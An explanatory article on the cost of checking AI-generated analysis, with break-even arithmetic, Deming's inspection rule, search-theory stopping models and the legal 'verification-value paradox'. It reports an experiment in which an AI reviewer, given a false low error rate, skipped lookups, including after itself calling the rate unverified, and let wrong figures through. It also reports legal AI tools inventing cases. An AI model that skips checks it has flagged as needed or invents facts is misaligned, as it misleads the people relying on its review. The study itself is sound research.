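# Human review of automated analysis: when checking pays off and when it does not end

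## What does it take to review the output of an automated analysis?

In human review of automated analysis, a person checks whether a computer's output, such as a diagnosis, a forecast, a piece of code or a written summary, is good enough to use. The software may follow fixed rules, or it may be a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and then generates text. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were writing about the problem by the early 1980s, mostly in relation to control rooms and cockpits. With language models, it now arises in offices too. The *verification burden* is the time, attention and skill that people spend finding out whether they can use an output. If it is large enough, even a tool that drafts in minutes may not save any work.

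### One memo, from draft to approval

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm covers thirty companies. Each company files quarterly results with the US securities regulator on Form 10-Q and annual results on Form 10-K. A language model turns each filing into a memo of about a thousand words, which the analyst must approve before colleagues rely on it.

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos, covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. They then ran an automated check of every claim against the official documents the agents had worked from. One memo, by the agent Codex, covers Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024. The estimated model fees for 360 Codex memos were $543, or about $1.50 each. The Home Depot memo reads well. It gives net sales of $39.7 billion, up 14.1%, and an overall view of "constructive".

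The analyst's time goes into checking. The automated check split the memo into 47 claims, of which 11 were opinions or disclaimers with nothing to look up. Of the other 36, 14 matched the sources, 11 matched in part, 4 could not be settled and 7 contradicted the sources. The most serious mistake concerns comparable sales growth, which leaves out the effect of newly opened stores. Three sections of the memo list it as "not disclosed", but Home Depot's earnings release gives a rise of 0.8%. This figure is important for a retailer, and the memo itself puts comparable sales first among the things to watch.

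The analyst then corrects the table to 0.8%, finds the other two places with the same mistake, and rereads the conclusion, which relies on one of them. This is *rework*, which means correcting or redoing an output after a check has found a problem with it. Approving the output takes a second. An error gets through if the analyst never looks up the line, or if the analyst fixes the table but forgets the conclusion.

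*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a thought experiment to compare the time taken to produce a one-page brief on three companies. Writing it by hand takes 90 minutes. An analyst who checks an AI draft against the filings and corrects two wrong figures finishes in 34 minutes, while a colleague who reads the draft, likes it and sends it on finishes in 6. The colleague looks far more productive if only time is measured, but the 28-minute difference is the time spent on checking and repair. When the colleague skips that work, whoever later finds the two wrong figures has to deal with the consequences.

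### Errors, escapes and false alarms

The *error rate* is the share of outputs that contain an error that matters, before any review. It depends heavily on what counts as one output. Luo and colleagues found that the sources contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, depending on the agent. Yet 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one such claim, and the analyst signs whole memos. A Codex memo has about 63 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.77% chance of being wrong, about 68% of memos would contain an error (1 − 0.9823⁶³). The observed figure is 37% because Codex's errors cluster, with an average of three in each memo that has any.

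"An error that matters" is harder to define than a wrong number. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a list of ten kinds of error for summaries of financial texts, including facts attributed to the wrong company, events placed in the wrong period, invented causes and missing qualifiers. The count by Luo and colleagues includes trivial contradictions and leaves out some serious errors, such as statements about events after the reporting period, because no sentence in the documents directly contradicts them. So 37% to 41% is a rough guide to the rate of errors that matter, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

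The *detection rate* is the chance that one check finds an error that is there. An *escaped error* is one that passes review and reaches use. Escaped errors are hard to count because finding them takes a second review. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes one such review, in which a language model proposed possible errors and expert annotators judged them. Of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had marked as consistent with their sources, 128, or about a quarter, turned out to contain factual inconsistencies.

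A *false alarm* is a warning about all or part of an output that is correct. People reviewed 200 of the contradictions reported by the automated check of Luo and colleagues and confirmed all but 12. The Home Depot memo may contain a false alarm. Its figure for sales per retail square foot, $556.90, appears three times, and the automated check marked it as contradicted twice and as partly verified once, so at least one of those labels must be wrong. How often the check misses real errors is unknown, because the paper's audit of claims marked "verified" still has placeholders instead of results.

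The last quantity is the *review ratio*, the time it takes to check an output divided by the time it takes to produce it by hand. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, gives figures for calculating it. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's version, a ratio of 0.27. Both figures are rough. The experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, though other reviewers validated their reports. The 109 minutes is the time graders took to judge deliverables in a study, where they did not have to answer for the work afterwards.

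### Why anyone reviews at all

One reason to review the output is that errors cost money. If a wrong comparable-sales figure is used in an investment decision, undoing the damage can take far longer than looking the figure up. Above some error rate, a check costs less than the losses it prevents.

Someone also has to answer for the result. The AI developer Anthropic publishes reference agents for financial firms, one of which turns filings and earnings calls into a draft note. Luo and colleagues report that, in the documentation, every draft is "staged for human sign-off", but that the package includes no systematic way to check individual claims against the filings, which leaves the analyst as the safeguard.

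Checking a memo also gives the analyst evidence of how often the model errs on this kind of work, which even a good memo can't provide if it goes unread. People tend to undervalue this evidence, probably because a check that finds nothing feels like wasted time.

Firms want a reviewer for these reasons, but two short papers from the 1980s raised the classic doubts about whether a person can do the job.

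Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argues that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch that it works properly. But if the rules are explicit enough for a computer, the computer applies them faster, and to more variables at once, than anyone can follow. The operator therefore cannot verify the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis even for that. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She adds that the knowledge a monitor needs comes from doing the work by hand and fades without practice, and that attention fades when nothing happens for long enough. *The ironies of human factors*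 (2025) restates her opening irony, that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the human contribution.

Not all of this applies to the analyst. A filing doesn't change, and the analyst can look for page 40 without the urgency of an overheating boiler. Anyone with patience can check most claims in the memo. But no line in the filing settles the "constructive" verdict, so the analyst again has to ask whether it seems acceptable. The point about practice also applies. An analyst who has written retail memos by hand knows that Home Depot publishes comparable sales and will question "not disclosed", while someone who has only approved memos may well accept it.

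Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, focused more on the user's authority than on their ability. He examined a hypothetical expert system of a kind then common, in which the user types in data and the machine offers a solution. On paper, the user is in charge and responsible for the outcome, but in practice they can only accept or override the solution. Woods saw a "responsibility/authority double-bind" in which the user either always finds grounds to reject the machine's answer or stops exercising judgement and accepts everything. He cites reports of this pattern with earlier decision aids, but his own paper is an analysis with no experiment. He wrote that very little was known about how well people tell good machine solutions from bad ones.

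Woods suggested measuring review with a model from signal detection. In this model, a reviewer has some ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a separate threshold for how much evidence it takes to reject one. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer can catch every error by sending back every memo.

Our analyst can edit a memo line by line and so has more freedom than Woods's user, but a lack of time removes much of that freedom. If all thirty memos had as many checkable claims as the Home Depot one, a full check would take 1,080 lookups a quarter, or 54 hours at the three minutes per lookup that Lijo assumes in an experiment. An analyst without that much time can do little more than accept or reject whole memos. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, applies the double bind to today's AI in *Catching AI's mistakes is a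 mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association carried. She compares the tool to a very fast intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and bears none of the consequences.

### Redoing, tracing and judging plausibility

How much the analyst spends, and what gets through, depends on how the analyst checks.

The most thorough way to review the output is to redo the work by writing the memo from the filings and comparing the two versions. Woods considered this a plausible strategy for filtering machine solutions. It pushes the review ratio to 1 or above, so the tool saves nothing, and it can do harm. Bainbridge cites a 1980 report by Ephrath of a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer. The hand-made version can also be wrong,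 so if the two disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy, with 2.8% of answers hallucinated, meaning that they contain things the source does not support. When its researchers examined model answers that an automated judge had marked wrong, they found that the human reference answer was sometimes at fault, and they revised 82 of those references.

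Tracing takes less work. The analyst follows each claim in the memo back to the table or sentence that supports it. This works only if each claim can be linked to its source, a property known as *traceability*. Bainbridge saw the need for it in control rooms, arguing that when an operator must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if faster methods exist.

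Tracing statements to their sources is a poor way to find missing information. A statement such as "not disclosed" has no page to trace it to, so refuting it means searching all the documents. Codex made 132 false statements of this sort in the study by Luo and colleagues, about a third of all its contradicted claims. Missing caveats are even harder to catch, because every sentence that remains can be traced to a source. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model shorten the management discussion in 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of its length. Across summaries of this kind, caveats, comparisons and other qualifying facts fell from 25% of the facts to 9%. Two other models then judged each company's outlook from the full text and from the summary. The verdict changed in 31.5% of filings, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the full text.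 The missing caveats contributed to these changes, since putting them back restored the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% for other omitted facts. Because the judges were language models, the share of human investors who would change their minds is unknown.

The quickest check is to read only the output and ask whether it looks plausible. Woods wondered whether people could filter bad solutions by noticing that an output "looks funny" for its type of problem. Sometimes they can. A reviewer needs no source to spot the inconsistency in an example from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), in which a document puts annual demand for hip joint systems at 285,995 units and then lists three types that add up to 276,609.

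The Home Depot memo has a better example. Its section on the latest quarter gives net sales of $39.7 billion for the whole company but $52.8 billion for building materials alone. The figures for the three product lines look like full-year totals. For each product line, the automated check had matched one of the two numbers to the sources, and it labelled all three "partially verified". Tracing the numbers one by one let the error through, but an attentive reader would catch it in ten seconds. The same reader would probably accept "comparable sales growth: not disclosed", which looks ordinary.

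### Review that shrinks and review that repeats

Over many memos, checking can go one of two ways.

Less review is needed when someone has counted the errors and found them to be rare. In an experiment by Lijo, a small language model drafted 140 briefs from recent filings, and an exact automatic audit found no errors. Assuming the briefs are independent, which Lijo concedes is generous, the error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs he had assumed, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. He concludes that the review could have been skipped, "but only because someone counted". An analyst with a record like that could stop reading every memo in full and lose little.

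Review can also continue with no clear end. A writer usually knows when a memo is finished, but a checker, as Feigh points out, does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take, and finding one starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. Errors in Codex's memos come in clusters, so finding one is a reason to look for more. Nothing in the text marks the claims that need attention, so the analyst who has corrected comparable sales still has the other 35 checkable claims to worry about. Unless the analyst learns something from the corrections about where the tool goes wrong, they have to start over with the next company's memo.

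## When is a check worth what it costs?

A check takes time whether or not it finds anything, so it is worth doing only if preventing errors justifies that time. This is easiest to calculate for a single output that a firm can either accept as is or send to a reviewer.

### The rule for one output

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for one field that software has read from a scanned document, such as the total on an invoice. The same algebra works for a memo. It has four terms:

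- q is the probability that the output is correct before anyone looks at it.
- L is the loss if someone uses a wrong output.
- c is the cost of the review, in the same units as L.
- r is the *residual error*, the chance that the output is still wrong after the review.

A firm that accepts the output unread loses L whenever the output is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − q)L. A firm that reviews the output pays c every time and still loses L with probability r, so its expected loss is c + rL. Review pays when c + rL is less than (1 − q)L. Dividing by L and rearranging gives

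q < 1 − r − c/L.

Since 1 − q is the error rate, this means the error rate must be above r + c/L, the *break-even error rate*. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a check takes 20 minutes, an error that gets through loses the firm 600 minutes, and 3% of outputs are still wrong after review. Then c/L is 3.3% and the break-even rate is 6.3%. The firm should review a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but not one that is wrong 5% of the time.

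The term c/L compares the effort of checking with the harm an error would do. If the error would waste only 60 minutes, the same 20-minute check breaks even at 36%. This is why Lonkar rejects a single confidence threshold for all fields. A wrong date hardly matters in a search index but matters a great deal if it sets a filing deadline.

Even a free check helps only if the tool's error rate is above r, the share of outputs still wrong after review. If a tool gets 1% of outputs wrong and 3% are wrong after review, the reviewers have made the results worse. This can happen because people sometimes "correct" a figure that was right. Lonkar wants firms to record these unnecessary changes separately from the errors that reviewers miss.

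When r + c/L is 1 or more, review is never worthwhile, even for an output that is certain to be wrong. For example, an hour of checking isn't worthwhile if the mistake takes ten minutes to fix. A shorter check can also fail to be worthwhile if the reviewer misses too much. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes, an error wastes 30 minutes, and a wrong output has a 40% chance of still being wrong after review. If the output is certain to be wrong, reviewing it takes an average of 20 + 12 = 32 minutes, compared with 30 for accepting it. The rule compares only reviewing and accepting, so the firm can't use it to decide whether to use the tool at all.

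A fixed r is convenient but not very realistic, because the number of errors left after a check depends on how many there were before it. Suppose the reviewer finds a share d of the errors, spends k minutes correcting each one, and introduces no new ones. Each error found then saves L − k minutes, and the check is worthwhile when the error rate is above c / (d(L − k)). For a 20-minute check that finds 80% of errors, with 40 minutes per correction and a 600-minute loss, the break-even rate is 4.5%. A second check would need its own calculation, based on the errors that remain. Lonkar adds that reviewers differ in skill, errors can cluster and outputs can wait in a queue, all of which the simple rule ignores. His paper is theoretical and has no data, so a firm has to estimate the terms itself.

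Whether a full check of the Home Depot memo is worthwhile depends heavily on L. The memo has 36 checkable claims, so at three minutes each a full check takes 108 minutes. If an escaped error wastes ten hours and the check catches everything, the break-even error rate is 108/600, or 18%. Luo and colleagues found a contradicted claim in 37% of Codex's memos, so a full check seems well worthwhile. But if only a third of those memos contained a mistake that would have wasted ten hours of anyone's time, the relevant error rate would be about 12%, which is below break-even, and a full check would not be worthwhile.

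### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Manufacturers had the same problem with parts from suppliers. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave them a rule in *Out of the Crisis* (1986), and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) goes through the costs. On average, a fraction p of the parts is defective. Inspecting one part costs k₁. If a bad part gets through, the factory pays k₂ to take the finished product apart, repair it and test it again. The factory has to replace a bad part either way, so the replacement cost cancels out. Inspection therefore costs less when p is greater than k₁/k₂.

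This is Lonkar's rule with a perfect inspector. If r is zero, c is k₁ and L is k₂, the two conditions are identical.

In Deming's manufacturing example, a company tests the integrated circuits that go into its televisions. A test costs $0.30, repairing a set with a bad circuit costs $30, and 0.015% of circuits are bad. Testing saves money only if more than 1% of circuits are bad, so the company should have tested none of them. It was testing all of them, which wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. At a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction costs $0.25 and fixing a mistake later costs $500. Checking saves money if more than 0.05% of transactions have mistakes. The actual rate is 0.1%, so the store should check every transaction.

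The rule is to inspect either all of the parts or none, never a share such as 40%. If every part has the same chance of being bad and nobody can tell them apart beforehand, each inspection costs the same and saves the same on average. Each additional inspection therefore changes the total cost by the same average amount, so the total is lowest when either all or none of the parts are inspected.

*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) shows how little protection a partial inspection can give. Its example is a supplier that delivers 1,000 units a day and had three defective units in its last million. Without inspection, a day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 510 of the 1,000 units raises that to 99.8%.

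Deming's result depends on strict assumptions. The factory considers one kind of part at a time and has spares to replace the bad ones. It tests every finished product before shipping, and a product passes if and only if the part is good. The supplier's process must also be in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology writing in 1985, calls this assumption critical because one batch from a faulty run would upset the calculation. So, as SPC for Excel cautions, even a factory that follows the "no inspection" branch must inspect enough to know that the process is still stable.

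Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. Papadakis analysed manufacturing cases and found that full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. But in several of them, the hoped-for improvement had not come even after a long period, and he concluded that full inspection would be needed indefinitely.

Baudin accepts the logic of the formula but doubts that anyone can estimate its denominator, the cost of a defect. He thinks most of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The problem is worse for a memo than for a television. The factory tests each finished television and pays to repair any bad circuit, so it knows what the defect costs. A wrong figure in a memo may go unnoticed until somebody acts on it, and may never be found.

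The assumption that all items look alike is also weaker for written analysis. An analyst may know that the tool does badly with companies that have just changed how they report their sales. Memos on those companies have a lower q than the others, and Lonkar's rule can send them to review while the rest go through. Checking only some outputs makes sense when the reviewer has information that distinguishes them, which the television factory lacked. The error rate may also change, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tool overnight.

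### Tool plus review against doing it by hand

A tool's output can be worth checking even when the tool is not worth using, so the comparison has to include working by hand. The total for working by hand is the time it takes plus the expected loss from the worker's own errors. The total for the tool is the time to run it, check its output and correct the errors found, plus the expected loss from the errors that remain.

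In this invented example, a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and 3% of the results contain an error. Each undetected error wastes 600 minutes. Two automated tools each take 2 minutes to run, and correcting an error that a check finds takes 40 minutes. Tool A makes errors in 15% of outputs, and a 20-minute check finds 80% of them. Tool B makes errors in 30% of outputs, and a 50-minute check finds half of them.

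| Expected minutes per task | By hand | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task or running the tool | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Correcting errors found | 0 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Loss from escaped errors | 18 | 18 | 90 |
| **Total** | **78** | **44.8** | **148** |
| Total if nobody checks | 78 | 92 | 182 |

Tool A is worth using only with the check. Without it, the tool takes 92 minutes, more than the manual work. With the check, 3% of the results are still wrong, the same share as in manual work, so the only gain is the working time saved.

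Tool B should also have the check, which lowers its total from 182 minutes to 148, though that is still far worse than working by hand. But a manager who timed the work would record only 2 + 50 + 6 = 58 minutes, compared with 60 by hand, and would report a small saving.

Halving Tool B's error rate to 15% while keeping its slow, unreliable check brings the total to 100 minutes, which is still longer than manual work takes. Keeping the 30% error rate but using Tool A's check brings the total to 67.6 minutes, which is shorter than manual work takes. With these numbers, improving the check saves more time than improving the tool, though other numbers could reverse that.

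Since L is so hard to estimate, Lijo suggests reporting the loss at which the decision changes, which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the rate of escaped errors. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each escaped error loses less than 600 minutes. Tool B saves 2 minutes per task and raises the rate of escaped errors by 12 percentage points, so each error would have to lose less than 17 minutes. If the loss were that small, it would make more sense to leave the errors in than to spend 40 minutes correcting each one.

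Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because the language model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with the model and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the model was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Little consulting work seems to meet that condition.

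Checking also limits how much time any tool can save, however good it is. In GDPval, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to assess a model's version, which GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce. Lijo points out that if an expert assesses every output, the speedup can't exceed 404/113.5, or about 3.6, even if every output is perfect. If experts redo from scratch the 61% of outputs that graders did not prefer to the human version, the speedup drops to 1.12. The range is wide because nobody knows how long a failed draft takes to fix. Both figures assume that review catches every error.

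### How long to keep looking

The checks described so far take a fixed amount of time, but a reviewer can usually stop sooner or look for longer. Lijo models this choice with a formula from 1940s naval search theory. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 98% in 20. Each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before, unlike in Deming's factory, where the last inspection is worth as much as the first.

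A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. Each minute gives roughly a 1 in κ chance of finding a remaining error, and finding it saves L − k minutes, where L is the time lost to an escaped error and k is the time a correction takes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile if the share of drafts with an undiscovered error is above κ/(L − k). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, L is 600 and k is 10, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

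Two of his propositions follow from this stopping point. First, as long as the tool's error rate is above 0.85%, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review, because the reviewer always searches until that share is left. Above this threshold, a better tool speeds up the work but doesn't improve its quality. Second, checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 6 minutes for a tool with 3% errors to about 18 minutes for one with 30%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes, until the rate drops below the threshold and checking stops.

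His third proposition concerns a reviewer who thinks the tool is better than it is. If the reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value, the working time falls by about 12 minutes per task, but the total time rises by 33.5 minutes once the time lost to additional escaped errors is included. If the reviewer instead believes the error rate is ten times its true value, the total rises by only 7 minutes, so a firm that doesn't know the error rate should assume a high one.

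These results assume that each draft has at most one important error, that there are no false alarms, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer cares about the firm's loss as much as about their own time. Errors in Codex's memos come in clusters, which breaks the first assumption. When Lijo replaced the search formula with other detection curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm, and the share of drafts with an escaped error did not stay constant. But over-trust did not make the work slower or better in any of his 12 comparisons, and his proof of that result holds for any detection curve.

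He then tested part of the model on AI reviewers, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each brief contained nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from quarterly filings published after the reviewer's training data ended. A brief had either no error or one that Lijo had planted, such as two transposed digits, a figure from an earlier period or another company's number. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief.

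Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that got through counted as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so the break-even error rate was 4.5% (27 minutes out of 600). Tool A's check has the same break-even rate by coincidence. The analysed run had 540 separate sessions across all the experiments. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis code before the run, after a pilot, but did not register them externally.

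In 120 of these reviews, he told the reviewer the true error rate. The model in his paper predicts a gradual increase in checking as the error rate rises. Average checking did increase, but 96% of the reviews included either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviews included no lookups. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30, just over half included all nine. At 10% and above, every review included all nine.

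These reviewers, much like Deming's factory, checked everything or nothing. As in the factory, that would be the best policy within a brief if a reviewer picked lines at random, because each lookup would have about the same chance of finding the error. But the reviewer did better than random. When Lijo allowed it a single lookup on briefs with a planted error, it caught 32% of the errors, and with three lookups it caught 48%. At a 5% error rate, one lookup takes 3 minutes and leaves an expected loss of 20.4 minutes, for a total of 23.4. That is less than the 27 for checking everything or the 30 for checking nothing. The reviewers missed this, but the mistake was small, losing them 3.6 minutes per brief when they checked everything and 6.6 when they checked nothing.

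The finding may be only weak evidence about judgement, because the instructions supplied both prices and the reviewers did the arithmetic they had been given. In all 20 reviews that made at most one lookup at a 2% error rate, the output spelled out the cost comparison. People rarely know L or the error rate so exactly, and Lijo says the experiment provides no direct evidence about them.

In another part of the experiment, Lijo took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer that it was 3%, which is below the break-even rate for checking. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, whereas it checked at least something in every review with the correct rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. Based on the minutes assigned to each check and each escaped error, the false rate saved 21 minutes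 of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. In another set of 40 reviews, he added an instruction to treat claims about the tool's record as unverified. This hardly helped, as in 26 of them the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing.

In these comparisons, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error, and every failure came from not looking up such a line. This task is much easier than most reviews because checking a printed statement settles whether a figure is right. Lijo also planted the errors himself, which may make them easier to catch than natural ones, and he tested only one reviewer model.

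The test was also meant to cover natural errors, but the smaller model that wrote the drafts made none. In 20 of those briefs, the reviewer knew nothing about the drafter's record, checked every line and changed nothing. Drafting with the small model and reviewing with the larger one cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger one write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. A firm can avoid this waste only if it knows the error rate, which it can learn only by checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below a given threshold, it needs to check a number of outputs roughly equal to 3 divided by the threshold and find no errors. That is about 67 briefs for a threshold of 4.5%, and 352 for 0.85%.

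### Does verification cancel the gain in legal work?

Lawyers, who can face a judge's reprimand for citing an invented case, have had an especially heated argument about whether review cancels out the savings from AI. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any efficiency gain from AI in legal practice brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. A commentary published by Xira quotes his test, which is to subtract the cost of verification from the savings in time and money.

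Yuvaraj gives his reasons in a shorter article for general readers. AI tools can't distinguish true statements from false ones, and he cites a study in which even tools made for law firms gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time. Lawyers also can't see how the tools reached an answer. They must stand by everything they produce, so they have to verify it exhaustively. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

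Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply on a Canadian legal website, rejects nearly all of this. It argues that AI creates no new duty because lawyers already verify everything, including memos from junior colleagues and reports from experts. It also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from scratch, even with verification. Finally, it objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of lawyers' time, assumes that people are more accurate than they are, and judges AI by general-purpose chatbots and outdated studies.

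The reply is right that manual work includes verification too. Suppose (again with invented numbers, and ignoring errors that escape review) that a research note takes 300 minutes by hand, including 120 minutes reading the cases it relies on. A tool drafts the note in 5 minutes. The lawyer still spends 120 minutes reading the cases, then 60 looking for two cases that turn out not to exist and 60 searching for cases the tool missed. The total is 245 minutes, so the tool saves 55 minutes rather than the 295 it would save if the lawyer had nothing left to do. Only the two searches are new work, and Yuvaraj's argument is more convincing the longer they take.

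However, the reply's second point is that many litigators don't read the cases they cite and rely instead on summaries or on citations taken from earlier documents. If so, verification is not already part of their work, which weakens the reply's case. A lawyer who skips the reading finishes the note in 180 minutes by hand. Using the tool with proper verification takes 65 minutes longer, though the result may well be better.

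The comparison should also include human error, which the table above counts as 18 minutes of expected loss. If people made errors in 10% of results instead of 3%, the expected total for manual work would rise to 120 minutes. Tool A would then be much better than manual work, but Tool B would still be worse. So human error is a reason to use AI only where review of its output is reasonably effective.

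The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. A reader who has practised law for more than thirty years objects in a comment below the reply that lawyers using established research methods find real cases, whereas a tool can invent them. A judge is likely to treat a fabricated case more harshly than a weak citation. If each error that escapes the check on Tool A loses the user more than about 1,700 minutes, while each human error still loses 600, the tool is worse than manual work even though the check catches 80% of its errors.

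The weakest part of the paradox is the word "correspondingly", because nothing in the formula makes checking time rise to match the time saved in drafting. If a new model drafts the note in one minute instead of five, the cases still take as long to read. Yuvaraj explains the link differently, saying that mistakes do more damage as people trust AI more. In Lijo's model, however, higher stakes justify only a little more checking. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, raising the loss from 600 to 6,000 minutes adds about 12 minutes to the best checking time.

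A professional duty to verify everything applies whatever the error rate is. In effect, it makes L so large that c/L is close to zero, and the lawyer has to check. Whether the tool is worth using then depends on whether the full check takes less time than the work the tool replaces. Checking a standard letter may take a few minutes, but checking research on a disputed point of law may take nearly as long as doing the research, and Yuvaraj is probably right about that case.

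Cybersecurity Law & Strategy (2026) interprets the paradox in much the same way, with verification a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work. When the stakes are low, even a poor tool can be worth using. If an escaped error wastes 60 minutes instead of 600, Tool B with no check takes 20 minutes per task, compared with 61.8 by hand, and its 50-minute check would always take more time than it saves.

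Neither side has the measurements needed to settle the matter. The reply mentions a study of firms that use these tools but gives no figures from it. Its claim that Yuvaraj blames general-purpose chatbots is at best half right. In a passage quoted in the reader's comment, his paper also describes the AI search functions of Westlaw and Lexis, the leading legal databases, as unreliable.

The same reader raises a problem for the formulas, which all assume that one can estimate how long a check takes. In Lijo's model, the reviewer finds an error after κ minutes on average, but a lawyer looking for an invented case will never find it. An empty search result might mean that the case does not exist, that the citation has a typo, or that the case is in another database, so the lawyer has to decide when to stop looking.

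## Why does checking sometimes never reach an end?

A lawyer looking for a case that does not exist has no obvious moment to stop, and people who review other kinds of AI output often have the same trouble. *Repérer les erreurs de l'IA*, the French version of Feigh's (2026) article, describes an executive assistant who used AI tools to draft itineraries and briefing notes and found so many problems that she now sets aside time for thorough checking. This anecdote and Woods's double bind, which Feigh also draws on, make her account of open-ended work plausible but don't explain why the checking continues.

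Checking can continue without end for four reasons. Errors may be so hard to see that finding none is weak evidence that none remain. Corrections may create new errors. Review work may arrive faster than people can do it. And a firm may learn nothing from its past checks, so that each output gets the same scrutiny as the first. There is good workplace data on the growing workload. The other three explanations rest mostly on arithmetic, though parts of them have been measured.

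### When errors are hard to see

Let p be the error rate and d the detection rate. Of all outputs, a share p(1 − d)^k contain an error and still pass k checks. The correct outputs, a share 1 − p, always pass if there are no false alarms. After k clean checks, the residual error is therefore

p(1 − d)^k / (p(1 − d)^k + 1 − p).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of outputs contain an error. The table gives the chance that an output is still wrong after a given number of checks have found no error.

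| Clean checks | Each check finds 50% of errors | Each check finds 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 8.0% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 2.9% |

Suppose also that a check takes c = 10 minutes, an escaped error wastes L = 600 minutes, and corrections take no time. Another check is worthwhile as long as the residual error is above c/(dL). At a detection rate of 50%, that threshold is 3.3%, so the reviewer should stop after three clean checks, with a residual error of 3.0%. At a detection rate of 10%, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the reviewer should again stop after three clean checks, but with a residual error of 15.4%.

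Both reviewers have spent half an hour, yet the second approves an output with an expected loss of 92 minutes. Bringing the residual error down to 3% would take 20 clean checks, or more than three hours. Counting checking time and escaped errors, a policy of up to 20 checks takes an average of 192 minutes per output, compared with 117 for stopping after three checks and 120 for not checking at all. The second reviewer is right to worry about the output, but repeating the same check is a poor response.

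Reviewers should check for much longer when the stakes are high. If a missed error would waste 60,000 minutes, as it might for a lawyer with a duty to verify everything, the first reviewer should stop after 10 clean checks and the second after 48, which would take eight hours.

False alarms make clean checks even rarer. Suppose each check finds 10% of errors but also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. Nearly two-thirds of correct outputs would then trigger at least one false alarm in 20 checks. Passing all 20 would also be weaker evidence that an output is correct, since 7.8% of the outputs that passed would still be wrong, compared with 2.9% if there were no false alarms.

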